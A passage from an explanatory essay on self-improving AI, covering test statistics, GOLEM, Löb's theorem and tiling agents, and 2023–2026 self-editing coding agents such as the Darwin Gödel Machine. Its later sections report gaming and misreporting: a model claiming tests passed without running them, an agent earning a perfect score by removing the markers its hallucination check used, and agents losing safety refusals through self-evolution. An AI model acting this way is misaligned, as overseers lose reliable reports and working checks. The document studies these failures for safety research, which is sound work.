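With no failures in n trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 passes, this limit is 1%. A version that fails in one case out of a hundred would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. After 15 passes, the limit is 20% by this rule and 18% by exact calculation, so something that worked 15 times could still fail in one case out of six.

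The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the passes alone cannot establish this. At a 1% failure rate, a program that does a thousand tasks a day fails ten times a day. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the safety people want, and the same rule gives the 300 million trials in the argument about a million consecutive rewrites.

The 95% also applies only to one version tested once. A self-improving system tries many candidates and keeps those that pass. If it tests a hundred candidates that each fail in 1% of cases, about five will pass all 300 trials by luck. Their test records will be identical to a good version's, so the system will install one of them.

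### When use differs from the test

This assumes that the trials resemble the cases the new version will meet later. Suppose 5% of real cases are of a kind the testers never included, and the new version fails in half of those. It will then fail in at least 2.5% of all cases, however well it did in the trials. Even a million more trials of the old kind would not reveal these failures. They would only lower the upper limit on its failure rate in the other 95% of cases.

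A new version can behave differently in real use than in a test because real use lasts longer. A program that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number runs out of numbers after 49.7 days, so a month-long test cannot show what it does then. Switching to the new version can also change the conditions it runs in, because people give harder tasks to a better program and other programs adapt to it, as code at Google had adapted to the old sorting routine. A new version that can tell a test from real use can also behave well in the test and badly in use, and AI companies have since had to deal with models that recognise tests.

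Engineers have partial remedies. They can feed real inputs to the new version while the old one stays in charge, and compare the answers. This tests the new version on the right cases, but it does not show how people or other programs would react to the new answers, because nobody receives them. Engineers can then let the new version handle a small share of the real work, with the old one ready to take over again. This gives a better measurement, but it is no longer a test in isolation, and it means accepting some harm.

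### Goertzel's GOLEM

Even rwallace described what he would do if he came to believe in both the danger and recursive self-improvement. He thought it was impossible to build a provably safe AI with the tools of 2009, so he would build a series of self-improving AIs, the early ones with little intelligence and crude safeguards. He would use each to develop better safeguards for the next, though he did not guarantee that this would work.

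Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher in general-purpose AI, designed a more definite arrangement in *GOLEM* (2014). GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, can run other AI programs inside it. An operating program controls what the system does in the world, and a searcher looks for better operating programs. The system records its past states, actions and surroundings, and a predictor uses this record to estimate what would happen if a candidate took control. A goal evaluator rates the predicted futures, and the candidate replaces the current program if its predicted futures are better than the current program's.

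Suppose, to use an example that is not Goertzel's, that a warehouse robot has a record of 10,000 deliveries, of which 9,500 arrived on time. The searcher proposes a new route planner, and the predictor estimates that 9,800 would have arrived on time with it. The goal evaluator also counts broken goods, so the predictor has to estimate those too. If the estimated breakages are no different, the system installs the planner without first trying it on the robot.

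Goertzel wanted the system to be steadfast, meaning that over a long period it should either keep pursuing its original goals or stop acting altogether. The operating program may change beyond recognition, but in the basic design the goal evaluator and the outer loop that compares candidates stay fixed. He argued informally, without claiming a proof, that such a system could become much more intelligent and keep its goals.

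The fixed part resembles the layer of code that Lenat finally locked, but its purpose is clearer. An operating program that wrote its own name into a list of successes would gain nothing, because the evaluator evaluates the predicted state of the world, not the list. This protection fails if the predictor represents the world only through sensor readings, because the evaluator would then rate a candidate that tampers with the sensors highly.

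The predictor is also least reliable for radical improvements, where the system needs it most, because the record contains little evidence about them. If the new planner saves time by driving twice as fast as the robot has ever driven, the record contains nothing about breakages at that speed, and the estimate is a guess. Designers could make the system safer by having it reject candidates that go far beyond the record, but this would limit it to small improvements for most of the time it runs.

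### Experience in place of proof

Schmidhuber later co-wrote *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016) with Steunebrink and Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher in Reykjavik. The paper proposes a design that does without the Gödel machine's proofs. The three objected that researchers studying recursive self-improvement usually start with an agent and a candidate change, and ask whether the agent can prove the change beneficial and safe. This leaves out where the change comes from and assumes the agent is already able to evaluate it. They considered these the more important problems.

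They had another reason for giving up full proofs. An agent that knows its world only in part has to take its premises from experience. A proof from such premises can be valid and still be no more reliable than the experience behind them. Searching for a proof also uses time and memory, which are limited for a real agent.

In their alternative, experience-based AI, the system's knowledge consists of many small pieces. The system adds a new piece alongside the existing ones without first determining whether it is good. The piece then gains or loses influence depending on whether experience supports it. AERA, the architecture Steunebrink was working on in 2013, does roughly this with small models, which gain or lose influence according to how well they predict. Since a single addition changes little, a bad one should usually do little harm before the system stops relying on it.

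The design then relies heavily on education. A teacher chooses what the system experiences and in what order, and tests whether it has understood each lesson before going on. The three researchers wanted a theory of how to test how well an agent understands what it has learned. The design depends on such a theory, but they had not finished one.

The approach has an advantage over a single examination before installation, because each piece of knowledge is tested for as long as the system uses it. After 15 successes the failure rate might still be 18%, but after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. These trials take place in the world where the system works rather than in a copy of it, so the failures happen there too. This is acceptable while a failure means a dropped cup. The approach doesn't help with a piece of knowledge whose first failure does lasting damage, or with two pieces that each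 have a good record and fail only when combined.

A teacher can keep early failures from doing much harm by limiting what the young system controls. But someone eventually has to relax those limits, based on tests the system passed while they were in place.

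## The difficulty of proving a successor trustworthy, from 2011

A proof that a successor is safe would also hold outside the test environment. Yudkowsky wanted such a proof for every rewrite, but in a 2011 talk on open problems he said that a program that acts only on proofs seems unable to prove that an equally good successor is safe, even if the successor is an exact copy.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 draft paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on this gap. With help from Paul Christiano and Mihaly Barasz, they refined it at two workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses "tiling" to describe agents that build successors like themselves, which then do the same, the way copies of one tile cover a floor.

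### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent A has a formal theory T and a goal, such as never letting a database be erased. Before acting, A looks for a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that the goal will be met if A takes it. A may take any action that has such a proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents of this kind do not maximise utility.

One possible action is to build a successor, B, that follows the same rule but is faster and finds proofs that A would never reach. A cannot check each of B's future actions in advance, since it would have little need for B if it could work them all out itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use the term "Vingean principle", after the writer Vernor Vinge, for the requirement that a theory of trust allow for a successor whose choices its builder cannot predict. A therefore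 has to approve B on general grounds. It can read B's code and see that B acts only on proofs, but it also needs to know that whatever B proves is true.

### Löb's theorem

A theory that includes arithmetic can make statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and a number can encode it. Let □φ stand for "T proves φ". It would be natural to expect T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, which amounts to saying that T's proofs are reliable. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this almost never happens:

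If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can vouch for its own proof of a statement only if it can already prove the statement.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory then proves that □φ is false, that is, that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, the enlarged theory is consistent, so it has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

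The theorem can also be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose two identical programs each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, then both will find it and cooperate. T can prove this conditional, which has the form □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem T proves that both cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. A version of the theorem also holds for programs with limited time and memory, so the difficulty for self-modifying agents does not disappear just because real computers are finite.

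### Why the agent cannot approve its equal

Let Safe(b) be the statement that action b is safe, and suppose that B uses the same theory as A. The obstacle then takes five lines:

1. B takes an action b only if T proves Safe(b).
2. To approve B, A needs a proof in T that whatever B does is safe.
3. A does not know which actions B will take, so it needs T to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Safe(b) for every b.
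5. One of these actions is erasing the database.

If T could prove the third line, A would be allowed to do anything. If T is sound and erasing the database is not safe, T cannot prove the third line, so A cannot approve B this way.

An agent A can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as A does. A has the same trouble trusting its future self, because that self will also act on proofs that A has not yet seen. The Gödel machine's critics raised a different problem, that some useful rewrites can't be proved useful.

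The first line already requires B to act only on proofs in T, which people often suggest as a solution. But A has no way to infer from the existence of a proof that what it proves is true.

### Three generations of weaker theories

An agent can prove that a theory weaker than its own is reliable. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ with the same kind of axioms about T₁. An agent A that uses T₂ can approve a successor B that uses T₁, since T₂ proves that B's proofs are reliable. B can likewise approve a successor C that uses T₀. C can still act on its own proofs, but it can't approve a successor that uses T₀, so the chain ends.

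Each generation can also prove less mathematics than the one before. The Goodstein sequence, a procedure on whole numbers, grows enormously but always reaches zero eventually. T₁ can prove this, but Peano arithmetic cannot. If the safety of an action depended on such a procedure finishing, B could take the action but C would refuse it.

Running out of generations need not matter much in practice. A program can describe T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ nearly as briefly as T₂, and anyone who believes that Peano arithmetic is true has reason to believe the whole series. A system that started from a 20-digit number could rewrite itself once a second for about three trillion years. The loss of strength is more serious, because a self-improving system can only move down the series. If it accepted a new mathematical principle, it could not approve a successor that used that principle.

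### The procrastination paradox

The 2013 paper included two constructions meant to avoid the descent. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a logician's reply to the paper, both give an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. One is an infinite series of theories, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each of which proves that the next is sound. Fallenstein reports in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but prove some false statements.

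A story about an endless sequence of agents, one for each time step, explains why. They all want a button to be pressed at some point, and each agent presses it unless it can prove that a later agent will. Agent 1 reasons that agent 2 will either press the button or prove that a later agent will. Since agent 1 considers agent 2's theory sound, it concludes that the button will be pressed later in either case, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way about its successor, so no agent ever presses the button, even though each has proved that a later one will.

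*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the fault to the endless series of systems in which each proves the next one sound. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky gives a general theorem, which he credits to Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. It states that if the theories in such a series extend Peano arithmetic, they have only nonstandard models, meaning they are true only of number systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. In such a number system, somebody presses the button, but at a step that no one ever reaches. The agents would get no warning, because they never meet a contradiction when, at every step, somebody could still press the button later.

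Fallenstein found a partial repair, an infinite series of sound theories in which each proves that the next is consistent, a weaker property than soundness. Consistency is enough for goals about what must never happen. Suppose a consistent theory proves that the database will never be erased in a given simulation. If the database were erased at step 500, the theory could also prove that by following the simulation to that step, and would contradict itself. Consistency is not enough for a goal such as eventually pressing the button, because a consistent theory could prove falsely that the button will be pressed. However many steps pass without a press, they don't rule out a later one.

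Designers could also change the goal so that pressing the button later is worth less. If pressing it is worth 1 now and loses 10% of its value with each step, agent 1 gets 1 by pressing it and at most 0.9 by waiting. Or they could give each agent a counter smaller than its predecessor's and have the agent at zero press the button, but that makes the chain finite again.

### Hiding the counter in the theory

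The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms never specify. Instead of a general axiom that its own proofs are reliable, the theory has a weaker one: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. Löb's theorem does not apply because the theory accepts a different statement from the one it proves.

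Suppose that A's goal is to keep the database intact for the next κ steps, and that A takes one step to build B, which uses the same theory and has the same goal. B will act only on a proof that the database stays intact for κ steps after B starts. A's axiom lets it conclude only that the database stays intact for κ − 1 of those steps. But A can check directly that the database stays intact during the step it spends building B, which brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. A can therefore approve B, and B can approve its own successor by the same argument.

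The guarantee covers only κ steps, though, and A cannot prove that κ is at least 100, or even at least 1. The agents can still always go on building successors, because no agent ever discovers anything about κ. This was the reply, in a discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, to a reader who thought the chain was finite because some agent would eventually discover that κ was too small. Even so, what the agents can prove about safety is weaker than what people would want to know.

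The reply also describes the work as part of a longer programme. These agents are satisficers, which accept any action that provably meets the goal. The next step would be agents that improve on a fallback plan. Both kinds are a long way from an agent that compares many possible rewrites and chooses the best.

In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar put the idea into working software using HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step). They implemented a principle that lets one conclude φ from "there is a proof of φ". They built a model of HOL4's logic inside the logic itself, showed that whatever the logic proves is true in the model, and then showed that φ has the same meaning inside the model as outside. As Löb's theorem requires, this took an extra assumption, the existence of an extremely large infinite set. With an endless hierarchy of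 such sets, they could also implement something similar to parametric polymorphism. Their work showed that a machine can carry out this kind of reasoning in full detail, but it did not remove the need for stronger assumptions.

### Trust as a matter of probability

An agent might settle for believing that its successor is probably right. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction. If P is the system's probability assignment, then whenever

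a < P(φ) < b

the system is certain that a < P(φ) < b. It knows each of its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but not exactly.

The margin prevents paradoxes. Let L be the statement "P(L) is less than 0.5". If P(L) were below 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is L itself, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above 0.5, the system would assign probability 1 to L being false, so P(L) would be 0. P(L) must therefore be exactly 0.5, where the system cannot determine whether its own probability is slightly below 0.5. The result shows that such an assignment exists, but Demski and colleagues note that no feasible program can compute it.

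Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is something that a program can compute in principle. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where simple programs buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. The requirement is that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. The market's beliefs then get better with time, including its beliefs about itself. One of the results is a form of self-trust. For a statement φ, a probability p, and a later time m, after a long enough run,

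Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) is at least about p.

If the system now assigns a conjecture a 30% probability, and learns only that its future self will assign it more than 90%, it should immediately raise its probability to about 90% or higher.

This is close to what A needed to believe about B. But the guarantee applies in the limit, and nobody can say how long the system must run before it holds for a particular rewrite. Demski and colleagues write that the system's early beliefs "can be almost anything". The computation is also far too slow to be practical. Finally, the result concerns beliefs, so it does not yet explain when the agent should build a successor that acts on them.

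### Giving up some power or some logic

The logician's 2013 reply proposes letting the successor, B, think but not act, so that A considers B's conclusions and makes the decisions itself. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean limiting which parts it may change. If B hands over its full proofs, A can check each one and reach the same conclusion in its own theory, without relying on a general statement that B is reliable. But then the part that acts can never improve, and B's speed helps only when its proofs are short enough for A to check. Lenat accepted a similar limit when he locked part of EURISKO's code.

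A theory can also omit one of the rules that lead to Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three: an agent knows whatever it has proved; if it knows a statement and knows that the statement implies another, it knows the other; and if it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Together with sentences that refer to themselves, these rules give Löb's theorem for knowledge as well as for proof.

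The standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they are used for agents that can reason about their own reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a contradiction follows from the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. For belief, the assumption that an agent never believes a contradiction is enough to produce one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics that avoid this problem and, according to the paper, still describe human-like knowledge and belief. The problem also affects game theory and philosophy wherever they use the standard logics for such agents. The paper does not show that an agent with a changed logic would make good decisions about rewriting itself.

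### Whether real systems need this kind of trust

The usual objection is that no successful system has needed to solve the problem. Google's engineers replaced their sorting routine without proving that they would still reason soundly afterwards, and a trained neural network has no list of axioms that could include a statement of its own soundness. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* made this objection in 2014, noting that AI had recently succeeded because researchers moved from logic-based systems to statistical learning.

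MIRI's researchers chose a theorem prover for their toy problem because everything in it has an exact definition, not because they expected advanced AI to be one. They argued that if nobody can explain how an ideal reasoner with unlimited time could justify trusting a copy of itself, then something is missing from the theory of reliable reasoning. A learning system might rely on its successors anyway, but without a good reason. In one exchange, a defender of this work imagined a person's mind running on a computer and trying to edit itself a billion times with ordinary judgement. He thought that either its values would drift or it would stop well short of a billion edits because it wasn't confident enough in the next one. Formal proof was the only way he knew to reach enough confidence.

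The reply is a good reason to study the problem, but it does not show that practical systems will run into it. The obstacle is real for a design such as the Gödel machine, while a system that relies on tests meets other problems first. The five-line argument also assumes a specification of Safe(b), which nobody has for a capable AI in the open world.

Self-reference remains even without proof, however. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider any automatic check that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a new version. Suppose that success means printing 1 and the current program prints 0. A candidate can run the check on itself, then print 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected. The check therefore either accepts a program no better than the old one or rejects a real improvement, so no such check can accept all real improvements and nothing else. The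 same holds for a randomized check that errs at most a third of the time, and for a search that only has to find one improvement among the candidates.

They acknowledge that their result for a single check is close to Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out only a check that never accepts a bad change and never rejects an improvement. A check that rejects some improvements can still avoid accepting any bad changes, and requiring a proof from true axioms achieves this.

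Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees return if the check covers a limited number of candidates and runs each for a limited time, but the guarantees then apply only to the score within that time. The researchers construct a chain of updates in which this score rises at every step while true performance falls. For instance, if a test covers the first 1,000 steps of a run, an update could gain one point in those steps and lose two later. After ten such updates, the test score would be up by ten points and the total down by ten.

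### MIRI changes direction

By 2018, MIRI's researchers were treating tiling as part of a larger question, a change not prompted by any proof that the problem was hopeless. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, groups it with AI alignment, in which people must trust a system they build. The paper adds a harder version in which the successor must be more intelligent than its builder and still be trustworthy. A successor could be malicious, but the builder may also not fully understand its own goals and so may not know what to ask of its successor.

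MIRI explains its change of direction as a matter of priorities. In a November 2018 research update, it announced that much of its effort was going into new, mostly unpublished work, including a search for ways to build AI that would be easier to understand than existing machine learning. Two years later its leaders judged that this work had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) reports that the new strategy had eliminated the team that worked on these foundations. He continued to work on tiling elsewhere.

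### Tiling without proofs, since 2025

*Understanding Trust* drops the requirement of proof and defines trust more simply. An agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify it when given the chance. The paper's agents maximise expected utility. Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block agents who reason with probabilities, but he had no positive result.

Such agents can still fail to trust themselves. Suppose a being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying on heads earns an average of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. But once the coin lands heads, an ordinary agent sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays, so its way of deciding does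 not tile. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to every possible observation at once. Demski and colleagues show in a few lines that if results depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it computes it, self-modification never looks strictly better, because the agent could have chosen the same behaviour without it. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and so never has to trust a later self.

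Their main theorem is about an agent that makes each choice separately, without knowing its later choices. It relies on the strong assumptions that each self-modification changes the response to at most one observation and causes no further self-modifications. It also assumes that the agent's choices coordinate. Otherwise, an agent that would earn $10 for pressing a green button twice and $5 for pressing a red one twice might choose red both times because it expects its other self to do the same, and it would then have a reason to rewrite itself.

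Another assumption requires the agent to know how good its best future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding it, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They call their proofs sketches and describe the limits on self-modification as "obviously severe".

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated, anonymous follow-up, tries to weaken this last assumption. If the agent misjudges its best future choice by at most ε, the error does not grow through the argument, so no self-modification looks more than ε better than staying the same. The follow-up also argues that the average error goes to zero for an agent that learns over many rounds. It still needs either certain structural assumptions about the agent's choices or an agent that keeps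 exploring its environment.

The average can go to zero even if the agent never stops making large mistakes, for example if it is badly wrong only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Such mistakes are tolerable when each round is a fresh decision, but one mistaken rewrite can be permanent. Demski and colleagues expect some limits on self-modification to remain even in the most realistic theorems of this kind, because an agent that never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

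## Language-model agents that edit their own code and test the result, 2023–2026

EURISKO's edits to ordinary code usually broke it. Language models break code much less often, and from 2023 researchers used them to build programs that rewrite themselves. Each program makes a change, runs the result on test tasks and uses the score to decide what to build on, without proving anything about its successor.

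Eric Zelikman and three colleagues described the Self-Taught Optimizer in 2023. It contains an editable program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of other programs. The improver can also work on its own code. The system scores each new improver by the quality of the programs it produces, and so selects directly for skill at improving programs. The language model, the tasks and the scoring method stay fixed.

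Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues published in 2024, is a single system that both solves tasks and rewrites itself. According to Ren and colleagues, it rewrites itself by monkey patching, which means replacing a program's functions in memory while the program runs. It was meant to search through every possible agent design, but its language model stayed fixed.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, object that the tasks in such systems do not always require the skills needed for self-improvement. For instance, an agent that gets better at answering arithmetic questions may be no better at rewriting Python. They add that neither system explores changes that bring no immediate gain, so both can get stuck.

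### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Their own system, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses programming as the task. Rewriting an agent is a programming job, so they assume that an agent with a higher programming score will also be better at rewriting itself. The first agent consists of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a short prompt and two tools, one that runs commands and one that displays or overwrites whole files. They kept this agent simple to leave room for improvement.

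The system stores agents in an archive, which at first holds only this one. Each round begins with the random choice of a parent from the archive. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent with no children has a weight of 0.047 if it solves 20% of its tasks and 0.5 if it solves 50%, so the second is about ten times as likely to be chosen as a parent. After the second agent has produced nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as the first agent's. Every agent with less than a perfect score still has some chance of being chosen.

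Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, looks for a weakness in the parent. It receives the parent's code and the full record of a task the parent failed, including the official tests, which the parent did not have. It must propose one improvement that would help with programming in general and write it up as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code, as it would any other programming job.

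The resulting child runs in a sandbox with a time limit. It is first tested on ten tasks to check that it can still edit code, and if it can, it is usually tested on fifty more. The strongest agents on the harder of the two benchmarks are tested on another 140, since a score based on sixty tasks is noisy. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the main run, 51.3% of the children could still edit code.

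A bad edit is much less serious here than in a system that replaces itself, because the parent remains available. The system later uses the score to draw parents and to pick the best agent at the end.

An agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the archive, the random selection from it, the diagnosis by o1 or the tests. The language models' parameters are also frozen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say the design could in principle extend to agents that train new models, but they left this out because of the computing required.

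### Gains, and how much came from self-modification

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified is the human-checked version of SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages. The researchers also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed to find out which parts mattered.

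| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any change | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, the system could not use its improvements to find further ones, yet its SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. The gain was 11 points larger when improved agents did the editing. The corresponding figures for Polyglot are 14 and 10 points. Search with an unchanging editor therefore accounts for more than half of the gain on each benchmark, and the rest is the evidence for recursive self-improvement.

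A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000, so the comparison does not control for spending. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is small compared with the 10-point gap. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no such repeats for SWE-bench.

The archive made a larger difference. Without it, one poor edit becomes the starting point for everything that follows. The archive let the system keep developing a line of agents after a drop in score, and the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. An earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), always builds on the best agent so far, a rule that would have passed over those two ancestors.

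The successful edits look like sensible engineering. One let the file tool show a range of lines instead of only whole files. Another let it replace a piece of text if that text occurred exactly once in the file. A third made the agent start again, up to three attempts in all, if its answer to a task was empty or changed only test files. Later versions produced several solutions and used a language model to pick the best.

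### What the scores are worth

Some of the measured gain was luck. The search selected its best Polyglot agent by results on a small set of tasks, where that agent scored 38.0%. On the full benchmark it scored 30.7%, while the first agent scored 14.2%, about the same as on the small set. The gain therefore fell from 24 points to 16.5. The SWE-bench figure comes from at most 200 tasks, including those used to guide the search, and the project reported no score on all 500.

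Tasks that had no part in the search provide better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent showed only a small improvement on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. These results also make it unlikely that the agents had simply stored answers, which was possible because o1 saw the official tests when it suggested changes.

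The evolved code also improved results with other language models, but by very different amounts. On SWE-bench with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, the search had tested its agents with OpenAI's o3-mini. When both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the evolved agent scored only 1.3 points higher than the first. Switching to that model alone raised the first agent's score to 32.0%, slightly above the evolved agent's score with o3-mini.

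*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that if the models are frozen and the software and feedback available to the system also stay the same, one fixed program could simulate the whole process, including every change to the agents and the archive. Self-editing therefore cannot enable the system to compute anything that no program with those resources could compute. It can still make good results much faster to find, which is what the experiments measured.

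SWE-bench has lost much of its standing since then. The researchers already suspected that language models had seen it in training, and in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that confirmed this for some of the problems. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions.

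Memorization alone is a poor explanation for the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same model. Better tools might still have helped that model deliver answers it partly remembered. Faulty tests could also have misdirected the search. When a test rejects a correct solution, o1 receives a record of a failure that did not occur and still has to propose a fix.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

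During the project, the researchers noticed that Claude, when given a long record to read, sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of using its tools. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that worked on the project, explains that the invented log became part of what the model read next, so the model continued as though its changes had passed.

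The researchers tried to get the system to fix its own tendency to invent tool output. They added code that put markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it had imitated a tool's output. Agents scored up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, for using tools throughout and not inventing their output. The researchers instructed agents to leave the markers alone and hid the checking code from them.

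In 150 rounds, one line of agents made real progress, reaching a score of 1.67 out of 2.0. It first improved the logging, then tried several remedies, such as deleting reports of tool use when no tool had run. Another agent scored the full 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers that the check relied on. The check then detected no invented results, although the model could still produce them.

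This is the same kind of failure as H59, EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic, because in both cases the program could edit the record that determined the score. A rule that accepts changes by score cannot distinguish fixing a fault from disabling its detector, and here disabling the detector ranked first. More searching would not necessarily have helped, because disabling the detector was simpler than fixing the fault and took fewer steps to find.

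Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that agents gamed the score less often when the checking code was hidden from them. The sandbox did not prevent the problem, because the agent did nothing outside it. People discovered the trick by reading the edit, which was saved in the archive. Reading edits works when the change is a few lines long and the agent is only a few generations old, but the researchers expect repeated self-modification to produce code that is harder to understand.

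### Losing what nobody measures

A self-modifying agent can also lose a good property even when none of its changes raises its score dishonestly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested agents that changed themselves by retraining their model, collecting memories, making or importing tools, or rearranging their workflow. Several of the systems they list work in ways similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is not on the list.

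To test the effect of memory, the researchers used SE-Agent, which records strategies from its past attempts at programming tasks and consults them later. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After SE-Agent had collected strategies for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, the researchers asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

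The model's parameters didn't change. The only difference was programming advice the agent had written for itself, and the tasks it learned from gave no credit for refusing anything. Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that selection removes whatever the tests don't measure. Here three rounds of note-taking, a weak form of selection, were enough to produce the difference.

Retraining had similar effects. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself programming tasks and learns from solving them. Shao and colleagues tested models before and after this self-training, and all of them became less safe. They also repeated the training on two smaller models, checking safety every 10 steps for 200 steps, and found a gradual decline. An acceptance procedure that compares each version only with the previous one can easily miss a slow decline. If the refusal rate fell by one percentage point per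 version and the procedure allowed two points for noise, it would accept fifty versions in a row while the rate fell by fifty points.

Another agent, which trained itself to operate a computer, had at first avoided phishing websites and refused harmful instructions. After training it did neither.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory of past successes. The researchers wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them. In one, a medical assistant had received good feedback for reassuring people and suggesting deep breaths, and it gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the rewarded habit against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Because the researchers wrote most of these histories themselves,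 the figure measures how easily a misleading record sways the models, but not how often an agent would build up such a record in ordinary use.

Agents can introduce security risks through the code they adopt as tools. Agents built on leading models made and reused tools with possible security holes in over 76% of cases, and they failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time.

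One response is to test refusals and security along with programming skill, and to compare each version with the original as well as its parent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest including safety in the evaluation, which would catch a drop like SE-Agent's. But a safety test used to select agents becomes another score that the search optimizes, as the markers did. Designers can reduce that risk by keeping some safety tests out of the search and using them only to veto the final result, though each veto that sends the search back for another try reveals a little about those tests.

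### Judging an agent by its descendants

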